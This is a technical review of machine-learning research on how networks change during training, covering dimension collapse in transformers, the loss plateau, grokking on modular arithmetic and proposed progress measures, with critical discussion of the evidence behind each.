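Some theories predict an abrupt change as the amount of data increases, which is easy to mistake for a change during training. *A phase transition between positional and semantic learning* (Cui, Behrens and colleagues, 2024) analyses a single simplified attention layer that can solve its task by attending to tokens based on either their position or their meaning. With little data, the positional solution has the lowest training loss. The semantic solution has the lowest loss once the ratio of the number of examples to the size of the token representations passes a critical value.

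The result compares the best solutions for datasets of different sizes. It does not describe a single network that first learns a positional solution and later switches. Training on a large dataset could lead straight to the semantic solution or get stuck in the positional one.

The theory that inspired the stages of Hoogland and colleagues also concerns data. In Bayesian inference, which weighs all possible settings of the weights by how well they explain the examples, the favoured region is approximately the one with the lowest value of

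n × loss + λ log n,

where n is the number of examples and λ is the LLC. Suppose a simple solution has a λ of 5 and a complex one has a λ of 50, but the complex one has a loss lower by 0.01. The complex solution takes over when 0.01n exceeds 45 log n, at about 48,600 examples. Hoogland and colleagues apply the idea to training steps by analogy, and they write that the general connection between the two processes remains to be understood.

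Language models are usually trained on new text at every step, so the amount of data grows with training time and a single run cannot separate their effects. A researcher can separate them by training several networks on fixed datasets of different sizes and tracking each one for the same number of steps. If the change depends on the amount of data, the networks with too few examples will never show it, however long they train. If it depends on training time alone, it will appear after a similar number of steps in all of them.

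## The early collapse and recovery of dimension in transformers

Early in training, a transformer's hidden states usually contract into a few directions and then spread out again. Researchers have documented this well, in networks of very different sizes. Billa argues that it can be used to predict what a network is about to learn, but the contraction's connection to any particular task is much less certain than the contraction itself, partly because researchers calculate "dimension" in different ways.

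### Two formulas for dimension

Both common formulas start from the singular values σ₁, σ₂, … of the representation matrix. Each singular value measures how far the cloud of hidden states extends along one direction, and in a centred matrix its square is proportional to the variance there. RankMe turns the singular values into shares of their total and takes the exponential of the entropy of those shares:

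RankMe = exp(−Σ pᵢ log pᵢ),  pᵢ = σᵢ / Σⱼ σⱼ.

If k directions have equal singular values and the rest have singular values of zero, RankMe is k. The paper *RankMe* (2022) proposed the measure to predict how well representations learned from unlabelled data would work for later tasks.

The participation ratio uses squared singular values:

PR = (Σ σᵢ²)² / Σ σᵢ⁴.

The participation ratio is the effective dimension that determined the bias of CKA. Like RankMe, it equals k when k directions have equal variance and the rest have none, but it gives much less weight to small directions. For singular values of 7, 1, 1 and 1, the shares are 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1, and RankMe is about 2.6. The variances are proportional to the squares, 49, 1, 1 and 1, so the participation ratio is 52²/(49² + 3), or about 1.1. *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training*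 (Li, Agrawal and colleagues, 2025) uses a third version, which applies the RankMe formula to the variances and gives about 1.3.

| Singular values | RankMe | RankMe on variances | Participation ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5, 5, 5, 5 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 7, 1, 1, 1 | 2.6 | 1.3 | 1.1 |
| 13, 1, 1, 1 | 2.0 | 1.1 | 1.0 |
| 5, 5, 0, 0 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

The same change can lower one measure and raise another. If the singular values go from 7, 1, 1, 1 to 5, 5, 0, 0, RankMe falls from 2.6 to 2 while the participation ratio rises from 1.1 to 2. The values Billa reports are from the version in the first column, so they are not directly comparable with those of Li and colleagues.

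Centring also affects the measured dimension. Unless the researcher subtracts the mean, a vector that all the hidden states share counts as an extra direction, often the largest. Li and colleagues assume centred data, but Billa describes no centring step.

On centred data, rotating, relabelling or uniformly rescaling the units leaves all three numbers unchanged, so a change in any of them means the hidden state has reorganised. But a reorganisation does not always change them. In the colour-and-shape example, RankMe is 1.65 both before and after the network regroups its inputs.

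### Three phases in language models

Li and colleagues tracked dimension during the training of Pythia and OLMo-2 language models with up to 12 billion weights. At each checkpoint they ran up to 15,000 passages of web text through the model and took the final layer's hidden state for the last token of each passage. The loss fell almost steadily, but dimension went through three phases.

In the "warmup" phase, while the learning rate was still rising to its peak, the representation collapsed onto a few directions. Early checkpoints produced repetitive text that had little to do with the prompt. In the "entropy-seeking" phase, dimension grew two- to threefold. In the "compression-seeking" phase, it fell again as variance concentrated in the leading directions. The largest OLMo-2 model in the study appeared to go through further rounds of expansion and compression late in training.

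To connect the phases with behaviour, the researchers compared each Pythia model's predictions with those of a simple program that looks up the longest matching stretch of text in the training data. Agreement grew during the expansion and peaked near its end. Accuracy on TriviaQA, a set of factual questions, rose mostly during the later compression, while accuracy on SciQ, a multiple-choice science test, improved in both phases.

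The evidence for the phases is fairly strong, since they appeared in both model families and in intermediate layers, and persisted when the number or length of the passages changed. Their link to ability is less well supported. For each model, the correlation between SciQ accuracy and RankMe across checkpoints was between −0.62 and −0.89, with p-values as small as 3 × 10⁻⁹. These p-values overstate the evidence because neighbouring checkpoints are correlated. Accuracy also improved while dimension was growing, so the sign of the correlation must depend on which checkpoints are included. Li and colleagues call their findings primarily correlational.

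They also removed directions from finished models. When they kept only the ten largest directions in the one-billion-weight Pythia model, SciQ accuracy fell from 84% to 23%, about the same as guessing among four answers. When they removed only those ten, accuracy was 85%. They conclude that a measure of dimension should include all the directions, as theirs does. But their formula gives the most weight to large directions, and SciQ accuracy hardly depends on the largest ones. The measured dimension could therefore rise or fall considerably without any change in the part of the hidden state that the answers depend on.

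To explain the phases, Li and colleagues analysed a small linear network that sorts inputs into classes. The network reproduced all three phases when some classes were more common than others and the hidden state had fewer dimensions than there were classes. Language models meet both conditions, because some tokens are far more frequent than others and the vocabulary is much larger than the hidden state. The common classes separated first. The rare ones separated later and reused the directions that were already large, which lowered the effective dimension. When the researchers made all classes equally common, or gave the hidden state enough dimensions, the compression disappeared in this network but the warmup remained.

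The collapse also seems to depend on where training starts. *LLM Pretraining Shapes a Generalizable Manifold* (2026) compared two transformers as they learned to process time series, one starting from random weights and the other already trained on language. It reports that dimension collapsed throughout the randomly initialised network. In the pretrained network, dimension on time-series inputs fell only moderately, and the middle layers gained dimension. The pretrained network therefore seems to have skipped the collapse, which would mean that a transformer can learn a new task without first going through it.

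Even the dimension at step 0 depends on the size of the initial weights. Song, Li and colleagues (2026), in *A phase diagram for training and inference in language models*, measured the participation ratio of the tokens within each of 96 long documents. They built 156 untrained networks by replacing the weights inside trained models' layers with random numbers. The tokens' hidden states mostly ended up in few directions when the random weights were small and in many when they were large. Eight trained models from five families all settled in a small region around 117 dimensions. How far dimension falls at the start of training may therefore depend as much on the initial weights as on learning.

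Other training choices also affect dimension. In *Disentangling Geometry, Performance, and Training in Language Models*, Kulkarni, Springer and colleagues (2026) trained 108 small language models with different batch sizes, learning rates and amounts of data. They mainly studied the readout matrix, whose effective dimension depended strongly on batch size and on weight decay, a penalty on large weights. This dimension could differ greatly between models with nearly the same loss. The effective dimension of the final hidden states varied little and did not explain differences in performance. Kulkarni and colleagues advise comparing such measures only between models trained with matching settings.

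### Eight tasks in six small transformers

Billa asked whether the collapse comes before a network learns a particular task, which can only be tested with tasks that the network learns at an identifiable point in training. Billa trained six transformers, with between 405,000 and 151 million weights, on eight tasks at once: copying, reversing and sorting digits, comparing numbers, parity, addition, multiplication and modular arithmetic (finding the remainder of a division). Each task had three levels of difficulty, giving 144 combinations of task, level and network. The network learned the task at that level in 142 of them.

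The networks typically learned the easy tasks (copying, reversing, sorting, comparing and parity) within 2,500 steps. Addition, multiplication and modular arithmetic usually took thousands of steps, and the slowest case, multiplying two-digit numbers, took one network 56,000. To track the hidden states, Billa saved a checkpoint every 100 steps early in training and computed RankMe separately for each task, using the final layer's hidden states for 200 examples.

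RankMe dropped sharply within the first 200 to 1,000 training steps for every task in every network, then recovered. Its lowest value varied by task. It was about 2 for modular arithmetic in all six networks, even though the largest was 370 times the size of the smallest, but for multiplication it was higher in larger networks.

Billa suggests that the floor for modular arithmetic reflects the fewest dimensions the task needs, because remainders can be arranged in a circle, which takes two dimensions. This is doubtful because, at the middle level of difficulty, the networks reached the floor by step 1,000 but took 3,500 to 6,500 steps to learn the task. Singular values of 13, 1, 1 and 1 also give a RankMe of about 2, so a RankMe of 2 does not require two equal directions. One dominant direction with a little variation around it would fit a network that still gives nearly the same response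 to every question.

The collapse was strongest near the output. In a four-layer network working on modular arithmetic, RankMe at the low point was 8.2 in the first layer and 1.7 in the last. In an eight-layer network, the values were 14.8 and 2.3. The last layer's value was 30% to 84% lower than the first layer's in all 32 combinations of task and network that Billa checked. Once a network had acquired the task, its middle layers had regained dimension, but its last layer had only partly recovered. Billa's explanation is that the loss is computed at the output, so the layers closest to it receive the strongest training signal and adapt first.

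The same early drop appeared in three Pythia models tested on seven sets of language questions. RankMe fell 50 to 90% within the first 32 to 256 steps, then partly recovered. The sets with the highest RankMe in the smallest model generally also had the highest RankMe in the other two, including one 17.5 times larger.

### Whether the collapse foretells learning

Billa calls RankMe a precursor of a task if it reaches its minimum before the network acquires the task. With three seeds, this held for the hard tasks in all 54 cases counted. Another table in the study gives 89% of cases for the networks with 25 million and 85 million weights, probably because it includes the easiest multiplication problems, which those networks acquired within 900 steps.

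The design almost guarantees a rate this high. The dimension collapses within the first 1,000 steps on every task, and the networks acquire most hard tasks thousands of steps later, so anything that happens early in training would pass the same test. For example, the learning rate peaked at step 1,000, before any network acquired a hard task at the middle level of difficulty, so the end of the learning-rate ramp was also a perfect precursor by this definition. At the smallest network size, measures of the curvature of the loss and the variety of training gradients also scored 100%.

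A more formal check is to shuffle the pairs, matching each hard task's acquisition date with the collapse date of a different task. The collapse still comes first nearly every time, because all the collapses happen at about the same time. The rate for the true pairs is therefore no higher than the null distribution would give.

A useful warning should also be absent when no learning follows. The smallest network never learned to multiply two-digit numbers, but its hidden states for multiplication still collapsed at the expected time. Billa left this case out of the count because there was no time of learning to record.

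The Pythia results contain a similar case. Billa screened seven harder benchmarks and chose logical deduction, in which the model must work out the order of several objects from clues. The model with 2.8 billion weights got 0% right through step 10,000, 24% at step 50,000 and 50% at step 143,000, the end of training. RankMe on these questions fell to its minimum of 7.8 at step 32 and had recovered by step 1,000, which Billa counts as a lead of roughly 49,000 steps over the gain in accuracy. But RankMe on the seven easier question sets reached its minimum in the same early window, so the collapse did not distinguish the task that the model would learn late.

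In the model with 410 million weights, the dimension also collapsed at step 32, to a similar minimum of 6.8. But this model's accuracy on logical deduction peaked at 28% and then dropped to 4%, whereas the other model succeeded after its collapse.

RankMe's early value separated easy tasks from hard ones well, with 93% of comparisons in the expected order. Within either group, it predicted the order in which tasks were learned no better than chance. With only eight tasks, the separation could come from many properties that differ between the groups, such as the form of the answers.

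A stronger test would compare runs of the same network on the same task with different random seeds. If the collapse prepares the network for the task, its timing and depth should predict when each run learns the task. Control runs would also help, but this study has none because every network trained on all eight tasks. Training a network without multiplication, or with the multiplication answers shuffled among the questions, would show whether its hidden states for multiplication collapse anyway.

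Billa tried an intervention, freezing one layer of the smallest network for the first 1,000 steps. Freezing the last layer delayed the learning of three-digit addition by 14,000 steps, while freezing the first layer made it happen 8,000 steps earlier. With another seed, freezing either layer delayed it. Without freezing, the same network learned the task at step 7,500 in the main results and at step 19,500 in the freezing experiment. This 12,000-step difference between ordinary runs is nearly as large as the 14,000-step delay, and Billa accepts that the experiment provides no reliable causal evidence.

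### What the probes add

Billa's probes could still support the idea that a network's hidden state becomes ready for a task before its answers improve. At the last checkpoint before the network acquired each task, a linear probe scored higher than the network itself. With the smallest network, for example, the probe scored 75% on two-digit addition, while the network scored 43%.

However, the probe is scored on single characters and the network on whole answers. The sum of two two-digit numbers has two or three digits, so if a network got each digit right 75% of the time, independently, it would get 56% of two-digit answers and 42% of three-digit answers entirely right. The network's actual 43% is close to the lower figure, so the probe may have recovered little that the network wasn't already using.

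The different scoring does not explain every gap. On the five-digit reversal task, the probe recovered 77% of the characters. If its errors were independent, it would get 27% of the strings entirely right, but the network got none right. However, reversal is an easy task that the network learned at step 400, so this gap closed quickly and is weak evidence about long delays.

Both comparisons also lack a baseline from untrained networks, which is needed for probe scores. Billa acknowledges this problem for the number-comparison task, but it applies to all eight.

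The gains in probe accuracy are more persuasive than its level. In the smallest network, which has two layers, accuracy for addition, multiplication and sorting improved 3 to 11 times as much in the second layer as in the first, so training made the answers easier to read from the second layer. This does not show that the collapse caused the improvement, since a layer close to the output would be expected to show both changes as the network learns.

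### Controls that reproduce the early phase

*Invariance before structure* (Rajpal and Goodman, 2026) reports the kind of control that the transformer studies lack, but on a very different network. The network has a reservoir of 500 recurrent units whose random weights never change. A trainable linear layer compresses the reservoir's activity to ten numbers, the bottleneck, and a regression uses these to predict the next input. The inputs are paths of three-variable chaotic systems, such as the Lorenz system, a simplified model of convection.

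They tracked two quantities during training. The first compares how well the learned representation V predicts its own future with how well the single units X¹, …, Xᴺ predict it:

Ψ = I(V_t; V_{t+1}) − Σᵢ I(Xᵢ,t; V_{t+1}).

Here I is mutual information, which measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another, and V is the three main directions of the bottleneck. Many units carry the same information, so the sum includes it more than once. Rajpal and Goodman correct for part of this repetition, but Ψ still stays negative throughout, so only its changes are informative.

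The other quantity, Λ, measures whether networks with different reservoirs learn equivalent representations. The researchers varied five settings of the network, such as how strongly the reservoir responds to its input, across 100 combinations. They then estimated how much information about these settings remained in how well the representation encoded the chaotic system:

Λ = 1 − (information about the settings in the representation) / (information about the settings in the reservoir).

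A value of 1 means that nothing detectable about the settings remains.

Prediction error fell steadily over 100 passes through the data, but Ψ fell until about the tenth pass and then rose, reaching the midpoint of its rise by about the fortieth. Λ increased from the start, going from 0.78 to 0.96, and reached the midpoint of its rise by about the eighth pass. *Emergent Generalization by Representation Learning in Artificial Neural Networks* (2026) reports a similar fall and rise of Ψ in brain recordings from eight rats learning a maze.

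Rajpal and Goodman ran two controls that changed what the network had to predict. In one, they shuffled the target in time within its own sequence, and in the other they took it from a different sequence. Neither gave the network a real temporal pattern to learn. Ψ still dipped and Λ still rose, to about 0.85, but then Λ levelled off and Ψ never recovered. In all ten matched pairs for each control, the network with the true target gained more on both measures. A two-sided sign test gave a p-value of 0.002, the smallest possible with ten pairs.

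In this network, the early dip in dimension was not specific to the task, although the later rise was. In the true-target runs, the dip always came before the network learned the temporal structure, so someone who analysed only those runs might have taken it for a precursor.

The experiment shows that such a pattern can arise without the task, but not that the collapse in transformers is equally generic. Ψ does not measure dimension, the network has no attention, and only one linear layer is trained, whereas every layer changes in a transformer. The same design could easily be applied to transformers by training one on correct answers and an identical one on answers shuffled among the questions. If dimension collapsed in both but recovered only in the first, the recovery would be more likely than the collapse to be connected with learning the task.

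### Parallel hidden states during the loss plateau

In *What Happens During the Loss Plateau?*, Gopalani and Hu (2025) examined what a transformer does while its hidden states are collapsed. In their main task, the network receives 16 numbers and must copy the first, then output the sum of each neighbouring pair, keeping only the remainder after division by 17. A transformer with one layer and one attention head can solve this perfectly, but its loss plateaus before dropping suddenly.

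During the plateau, the network learned to copy the first number but otherwise tended to repeat itself. After about 50 steps, roughly 80% of its outputs were identical to the output that followed. The hidden states at all output positions except the first became nearly parallel, with an average cosine similarity of about 0.95. They were not parallel at initialisation, and they separated again as performance improved. In deeper versions of the network, the later layers collapsed most, in line with Billa's results.

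This collapse is somewhat different from the one RankMe measures. Gopalani and Hu compared positions within one sequence, whereas Billa, and Li and colleagues, compared different inputs. Cosine similarity is also sensitive to any vector the states share. The states (10, 1) and (10, −1) have a cosine of 0.98, but they point in opposite directions once their mean is subtracted. Nearly parallel states may therefore still have differences that a large shared component hides.

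The pattern also appears in larger networks. In four Pythia models, with 14 million to 2.8 billion weights, the average cosine similarity between the hidden states of successive generated tokens started at 0.4 to 0.65 and rose above 0.9 within a few training steps. In an OLMo-2 model, it fell from 0.93 at step 150 to 0.43 at step 600. Many of the Pythia models' early outputs repeated a single token, such as a line break.

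The small network's attention was already improving while the loss was still flat. Gopalani and Hu measured the share of total attention, in absolute value, that fell on the numbers needed for each output. This share rose gradually from near 0 to about 0.8, partly before the sudden drop in loss.

They then changed the attention during training. When they multiplied the attention on the correct positions by 10 from the start, the network learned faster, and the cosine similarity peaked briefly at about 0.6. Multiplying it by 0.2 or 0.5 prolonged the plateau and the collapse. In another experiment, they fixed the embeddings and the weights that control attention at their values from a finished run and retrained the rest of the network from random weights. The plateau disappeared, and the cosine similarity reached only about 0.45. Starting with trained embeddings alone, or with a trained feedforward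 block (the part of the layer that processes each position separately), did not help in the same way.

These interventions are good evidence that slow learning of attention prolongs the plateau, but weaker evidence about the collapse. Strengthening attention to the correct positions gives the network part of the solution, which could shorten the plateau and separate the hidden states independently of each other. Gopalani and Hu leave open why the states become parallel. It may be that a network that has not yet found the relevant inputs can do little better than make the same guess at every position, which requires only a single shared direction. The collapse would then be a consequence of not having learned the task. A researcher could test whether it also slows learning by penalising parallel hidden states during training, without directly altering the attention pattern, and checking whether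 the plateau becomes shorter.

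## Gradual internal change behind sudden success: grokking

In grokking, a network answers every training example correctly but fails on unseen ones, then long afterwards quite abruptly starts to get the unseen ones right too. Power, Burda and colleagues first reported this in 2022, in small transformers trained on arithmetic and similar tasks. During the delay, training accuracy is perfect and test accuracy hardly moves, so any sign of progress has to come from inside the network.

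The standard task is addition modulo a prime number p, for pairs of numbers from 0 to p − 1. With p = 113 there are 113 × 113 = 12,769 pairs, so researchers can train a network on some and test it on all the others. In *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer on 30% of the pairs. It soon reached 100% accuracy on these, but its test accuracy rose to nearly 100% only after about 10,000 epochs. They then worked out how the trained network does the addition.

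### Addition as rotation

The network turns each number into an angle. On a circle with 113 equally spaced points, numbered 0 to 112, adding b to a means starting at point a and moving forward b points. Moving past point 112 leads back to 0, which subtracts 113 from the total and gives the remainder.

The finished network uses five circles at once, numbered k = 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. On circle k, each increase of 1 in the number turns the point by w_k = 2πk/113 radians, or 360k/113 degrees.

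For example, 100 + 50 = 150, which leaves a remainder of 37 when divided by 113. On circle 14, each step is a turn of about 44.6 degrees. Ignoring full turns, 100 lies at 140.2 degrees and 50 at 70.1 degrees. These angles add up to 210.3 degrees, which is where 37 lies.

The hidden state holds each angle as a cosine and a sine. The attention and feedforward layers combine them using the identities

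cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb),
sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa) cos(wb) + cos(wa) sin(wb).

The readout then gives each possible answer c a score close to a weighted sum of cos(w_k(a + b − c)) over the five circles. Every cosine equals 1 when c is the correct remainder. A single circle would barely separate some wrong answers from the correct one. On circle 14, the wrong answer 45 is only 3.2 degrees from the correct answer, 37, and scores 0.998 against 1, but on circle 35 the two are 172 degrees apart. If all five circles have equal weight, 37 scores 5 and 45 scores 1.4.

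Nanda and colleagues tested this account by intervening on the network. If the account is right, the activations of the 512 feedforward units should matter only along ten directions, a cosine and a sine for each circle. Keeping only those directions halved the loss, from 2.4 × 10⁻⁷ to 1.2 × 10⁻⁷. Removing only those directions raised the loss to 5.27, worse than the 4.73 a network would get by giving all 113 answers equal probability. These results are unusually clear evidence that a network uses a particular arrangement of its hidden states.

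### Following the mechanism through training

Once the researchers knew the final mechanism, they could look for it at earlier checkpoints. They used a Fourier transform to rewrite the network's scores for all the questions as a sum of waves over a and b, and defined two losses.

The restricted loss is the loss after removing everything except a constant and the waves for a + b on the five key circles. It is low if the rotation mechanism alone can produce the correct answers. The excluded loss is the loss on the training examples after removing only those key waves. It is low while the network gets its training answers from memory, and it rises as those answers come to depend on rotation.

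| Phase | Epochs | Restricted loss | Excluded loss | Test loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memorisation | 0–1,400 | Stays high | Falls | Stays high |
| Circuit formation | 1,400–9,400 | Starts to fall | Rises | Flat |
| Cleanup | 9,400–14,000 | Keeps falling | Levels off | Drops suddenly |

The rotation mechanism therefore formed over about 8,000 epochs without showing in the training or test loss. Test performance improved during cleanup. In Nanda and colleagues' interpretation, weight decay removed the memorised solution during this phase because that solution needed larger weights than rotation did.

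Gradual changes inside the network could produce a jump in accuracy. Suppose that on an unseen question the rotation mechanism gives the correct answer a lead of g over a wrong one, while the remains of the memorised solution give the wrong answer a lead of m. The network answers correctly once g exceeds m, so the answer flips at one moment even if g grows and m shrinks smoothly. If m is similar for most questions, most answers flip at about the same time. This threshold cannot be the whole explanation, because the test loss does not depend on it and also dropped suddenly. The sum of squared weights also fell faster during cleanup than before it, so part of the change inside the network was fairly abrupt.

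The role of weight decay is less certain than these phases suggest. The networks in this study grokked only with weight decay or another form of regularisation, and the delay disappeared with enough training data. Other researchers have since produced grokking on modular addition without weight decay, in a network whose weights grew as it began to generalise.

Restricted and excluded loss are progress measures, quantities that change smoothly while accuracy still appears flat. Barak, Edelman and colleagues introduced the idea in 2022, and Nanda and colleagues showed that researchers could derive such measures by reverse-engineering a fully trained network. Both losses require the five key frequencies, which come from the fully trained network, so a researcher watching a first run at epoch 5,000 could not have computed them. Nanda and colleagues also acknowledge that their analysis took a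 lot of manual work, applies to small networks on one task, and cannot predict when test accuracy will rise.

Gu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Progress Measures*, call Fourier-based measures overly complex and impractical. They propose a simpler one, the average distance between the embeddings (learned input vectors) of consecutive numbers:

MED = (1/p) Σᵢ ‖φ(i + 1) − φ(i)‖.

They report that MED follows the test loss almost exactly. It can be measured before training finishes, but only if we know which inputs are neighbours. It also falls if all the embeddings shrink by the same factor, even though this does not reorganise them. In a network like the one Nanda and colleagues studied, if the five circles have equal radii, consecutive numbers lie about 3.7 radii apart, while two numbers picked at random typically lie about 3.2 radii apart. Learning that arrangement would move neighbours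 further apart relative to the length of their embeddings, so MED could fall only if the embeddings became shorter.

### Separating the encoder from the readout

Chou, Uzdelewicz and colleagues (2026), in *Two Speeds of Learning*, looked for measures that do not depend on the structure of the task. They split the network at its last layer and write it as

f(x) = Wφ(x),

where the encoder φ produces the final hidden state and W is the readout. They then tracked the two parts with several measures.

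The critical dimension describes how easily the hidden states separate by label. The researcher groups the states by their correct answer, projects them onto n random directions and checks whether a flat boundary can still separate the groups. If p(n) is the probability that it can, the critical dimension is

N_crit = Σₙ (1 − p(n)),

which is roughly the number of random directions needed for an even chance of separation. Chou and colleagues compared labels in pairs, using 30 hidden states for each label.

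In the colour-and-shape example, linear probes show no change, but the shapes remain separate when projected onto one random direction 16% of the time before learning and 84% of the time afterwards. By the formula, the critical dimension falls from 0.84 to 0.16. Rotation, relabelling and uniform rescaling do not change the critical dimension, so a fall means that the hidden state has reorganised.

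Chou and colleagues test the readout by training a new linear probe on the frozen encoder, using the same training examples as the network, and comparing the probe's accuracy with the network's. If the probe does much better on unseen examples, the encoder already separates the answers and the readout fails to use that separation. They repeat this test throughout training, so the first checkpoints provide part of the untrained baseline that probes need.

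Kernel–label alignment is the CKA between the similarity matrix of the final hidden states and a matrix that records which inputs share a label. It is high when inputs with the same label have similar hidden states. Under idealised conditions, including a frozen encoder and a readout that starts at zero, the unnormalised score is proportional to how fast a new readout's loss would begin to fall. Chou and colleagues compute the alignment separately for training and unseen inputs and take the difference.

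They studied three tasks:

- addition modulo 113;
- composition of permutations, where the network receives two of the 120 ways to rearrange five items and must name the result of applying one after the other;
- sparse parity, where each input is a list of 40 values of +1 or −1 and the answer is the product of three of them, always in the same positions, which the network has to discover.

The researchers trained a feedforward network and a transformer on each task, using three random seeds. They also trained networks that learned the same tasks without a long delay, by changing settings such as the amount of data and the initial size of the readout weights.

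Critical dimension fell gradually throughout training. Between 20% and 80% of its total fall on training inputs, and between 5% and 50% on unseen inputs, came before test accuracy began to rise. For the first two tasks, the rise was taken to begin when test accuracy passed 5% of its eventual maximum. This threshold is early enough that the result does not come from counting part of the jump in accuracy as part of the period before it. The parity transformer, one of the six combinations of task and network, is weak evidence because it clearly grokked with only one of its three seeds.

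The same jump in test accuracy can accompany different changes in geometry. During learning, the centres of the label groups came to point in more similar directions in feedforward networks, but in less similar directions in transformers. In both, the groups became smaller and spread over fewer dimensions.

### Were the features ever fixed?

These results conflict with a widely held account of grokking. In *Grokking as the Transition from Lazy to Rich Training Dynamics*, Kumar, Bordelon and colleagues (2023) propose that the network first fits the training data with roughly its initial features ("lazy" training) and only later learns new ones ("rich" training). *What Can Grokking Teach Us About Learning Under Nonstationarity?* (2025) describes the later phase as a significant and much slower reorganisation of the learned features.

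Kumar and colleagues give three conditions for the delay. The network's initial features must be poorly suited to the labels. The training set must be large enough for the network to generalise eventually, but not so large that test loss follows training loss from the start. Training must also begin in the lazy regime.

Theory and experiments both support this account. *A Theoretical Framework for Grokking* (2025) derives a fast phase in which the network approaches the lazy solution, followed by a slow drift towards the rich one. *Position* (2025), which models such effects with simplified linear networks, attributes grokking to a poor starting point. This explanation suggests that helping the network leave the lazy regime should remove the delay. The paper reports that methods for doing this, such as making the initial weights smaller or the target values larger, worked in various settings.

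If the lazy account is read strictly, the critical dimension should stay near its initial value until test accuracy starts to rise, then drop sharply. Because it falls earlier than that, Chou and colleagues conclude that the network was learning features all along, only more slowly than it was learning the readout.

The figures for unseen inputs test this better. A network can lower the critical dimension on its training inputs just by memorising them, since memorising also moves examples with the same answer together. On unseen inputs, an early share of 50% clearly contradicts the idea that features stay fixed, but a share of 5% is close to what the strict account predicts.

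It is also doubtful whether these networks met Kumar and colleagues' third condition. In five of the six combinations, the runs meant to grok used the ordinary initial readout scale, so they may never have been lazy. The results therefore show that grokking does not require fixed features, but nearly fixed features could still play a part when a network does start out lazy. The two accounts also agree on more than the dispute suggests, because a larger initial output scale could cause a delay by slowing the encoder relative to the readout.

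The evidence about the readout is less direct. Before test accuracy rose, kernel–label alignment was much higher on training inputs than on unseen ones. The difference was greatest around the time training accuracy reached 100%, shrank towards zero as the network generalised, and was much smaller in networks that learned without a delay. Chou and colleagues interpret this as the readout learning in a direction biased towards the training examples. However, the alignment is calculated from the labels and hidden states, without the readout weights. If it is high only on training inputs, the encoder has arranged those inputs by answer but not the unseen ones. The encoder may therefore have been memorising too, which makes it harder to separate a slowly improving encoder from an overfitted readout.

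### An MNIST example that may not be grokking

Chou and colleagues used the same measures to re-examine a well-known 2022 experiment in which Liu, Michaud and Tegmark produced delayed generalisation on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. The method is to multiply all the initial weights by a large factor, six in the new experiment, and train the network on only 1,000 of the 60,000 available images.

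Here the representation got worse before test accuracy rose. The accuracy of a fresh probe fell and the critical dimension increased, the opposite of what happened in the arithmetic tasks. The gap between training and test accuracy was also much larger for the network than for the probe, a sign that the readout had overfitted. Chou and colleagues conclude that the apparent grokking came from a poorly calibrated readout of a deteriorating representation. They add that the network ended at about 80% test accuracy, while a support vector machine, a much simpler classifier, can reach nearly 98%. That comparison is fair only if both methods were trained on the same 1,000 images.

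With ordinary initial weights and 10,000 images, the delay and the warning signs disappeared. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because changing the training recipe also removed the delay in the arithmetic tasks, which Chou and colleagues accept as genuine grokking. The two cases differ in the direction of the internal change before test accuracy rises.

### Spectral entropy and its exceptions

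Truong, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral Entropy Collapse as a Phase Transition in Delayed Generalisation*, propose a single number that should fall shortly before any network of this kind generalises. If pᵢ is the share of the hidden states' variance along component i, and d is the number of units, the normalised spectral entropy is

H̃ = −(Σᵢ pᵢ log pᵢ) / log d.

This entropy is the logarithm of the RankMe formula applied to variances, scaled to run from 0 to 1. With 128 units, an entropy of 0.78 corresponds to about 44 effective dimensions and an entropy of 0.609 to about 19.

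They trained one-layer transformers on addition, subtraction and multiplication modulo 97 and on the composition of permutations of five items. These tasks cover two kinds of mathematical group, because the order of the inputs can change the result when composing permutations but not when adding. They report the same averages for subtraction and multiplication, 21,560 steps and an entropy of 0.589. This would be a surprising coincidence for separate experiments, so it may be a reporting error.

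In ten runs on addition, the entropy started at about 0.78 and fell throughout. When test accuracy reached 99%, at step 14,360 on average, the entropy ranged from 0.584 to 0.654, with an average of 0.609. Truong and colleagues treat 0.609 as a critical threshold that each network crosses before it generalises, but the run that reached 99% accuracy at 0.654 had not yet crossed it.

Truong and colleagues date the collapse to the first time the entropy drops by more than 0.05 within 1,000 steps, about four times its average rate of decline. On addition, the collapse came before 99% test accuracy in all ten runs, by an average of 1,020 steps. However, 99% marks the end of the rise in test accuracy, so the network may already have been improving on unseen questions when the collapse was detected. On permutations, the same rule detected a collapse before generalisation in only five of ten runs.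 They attribute this to the length of the detection window, since those networks generalised much sooner.

The entropy also tracked a change in what the hidden states represented. In five runs on addition, the main directions of the cloud matched cosines and sines of the sum more closely as the entropy fell. The correlation between the entropy and the closeness of the match averaged −0.82. Shared trends may account for much of that correlation, but the growing match connects the falling entropy with the kind of circles that Nanda and colleagues found.

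To test whether the fall in entropy matters, Truong and colleagues mixed 10% of another example's hidden state into each hidden state during training and averaged the loss with and without this mixing. The mixing delayed generalisation from step 14,360 to about 19,400 (p = 0.044). In a control, they kept the mixing and also rescaled the weights to match their overall size in ordinary runs. Of 30 such networks, 28 generalised, at step 22,664 on average. They conclude that the collapse in entropy, not the size of the weights, mainly drives generalisation.

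The experiment does not isolate entropy, though. If two independently chosen hidden states have covariance Σ, the mixture of 90% of one and 10% of the other has covariance

(0.9² + 0.1²)Σ = 0.82Σ.

Every variance shrinks by the same factor, so the shares pᵢ and the entropy do not change. Any effect on the entropy must therefore come from what the network learns when it trains on contaminated hidden states, and such training could slow learning for many reasons unrelated to entropy. Truong and colleagues acknowledge that such side effects remain possible. Rescaling the weights may also cause a delay, which could be tested with a run that uses rescaling but no mixing. All ten networks in the original mixing experiment eventually generalised, so if mixing kept their entropy above the threshold, as Truong and colleagues report, crossing the threshold is not necessary for generalisation.

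A fall in entropy is also not sufficient for generalisation, because it shows only that the hidden states are concentrating in fewer directions, and those directions may have nothing to do with the rule. In a feedforward network trained on addition modulo 41, entropy fell from 0.76 to 0.15, but test accuracy stayed near zero for 80,000 steps and the hidden states never lined up with the cosines and sines. A transformer generalised on the same task at about step 1,600. Truong and colleagues suggest that feedforward networks lack the built-in tendency to find circular features. That cannot be true of all feedforward networks, because the one trained by Chou and colleagues grokked addition modulo 113.

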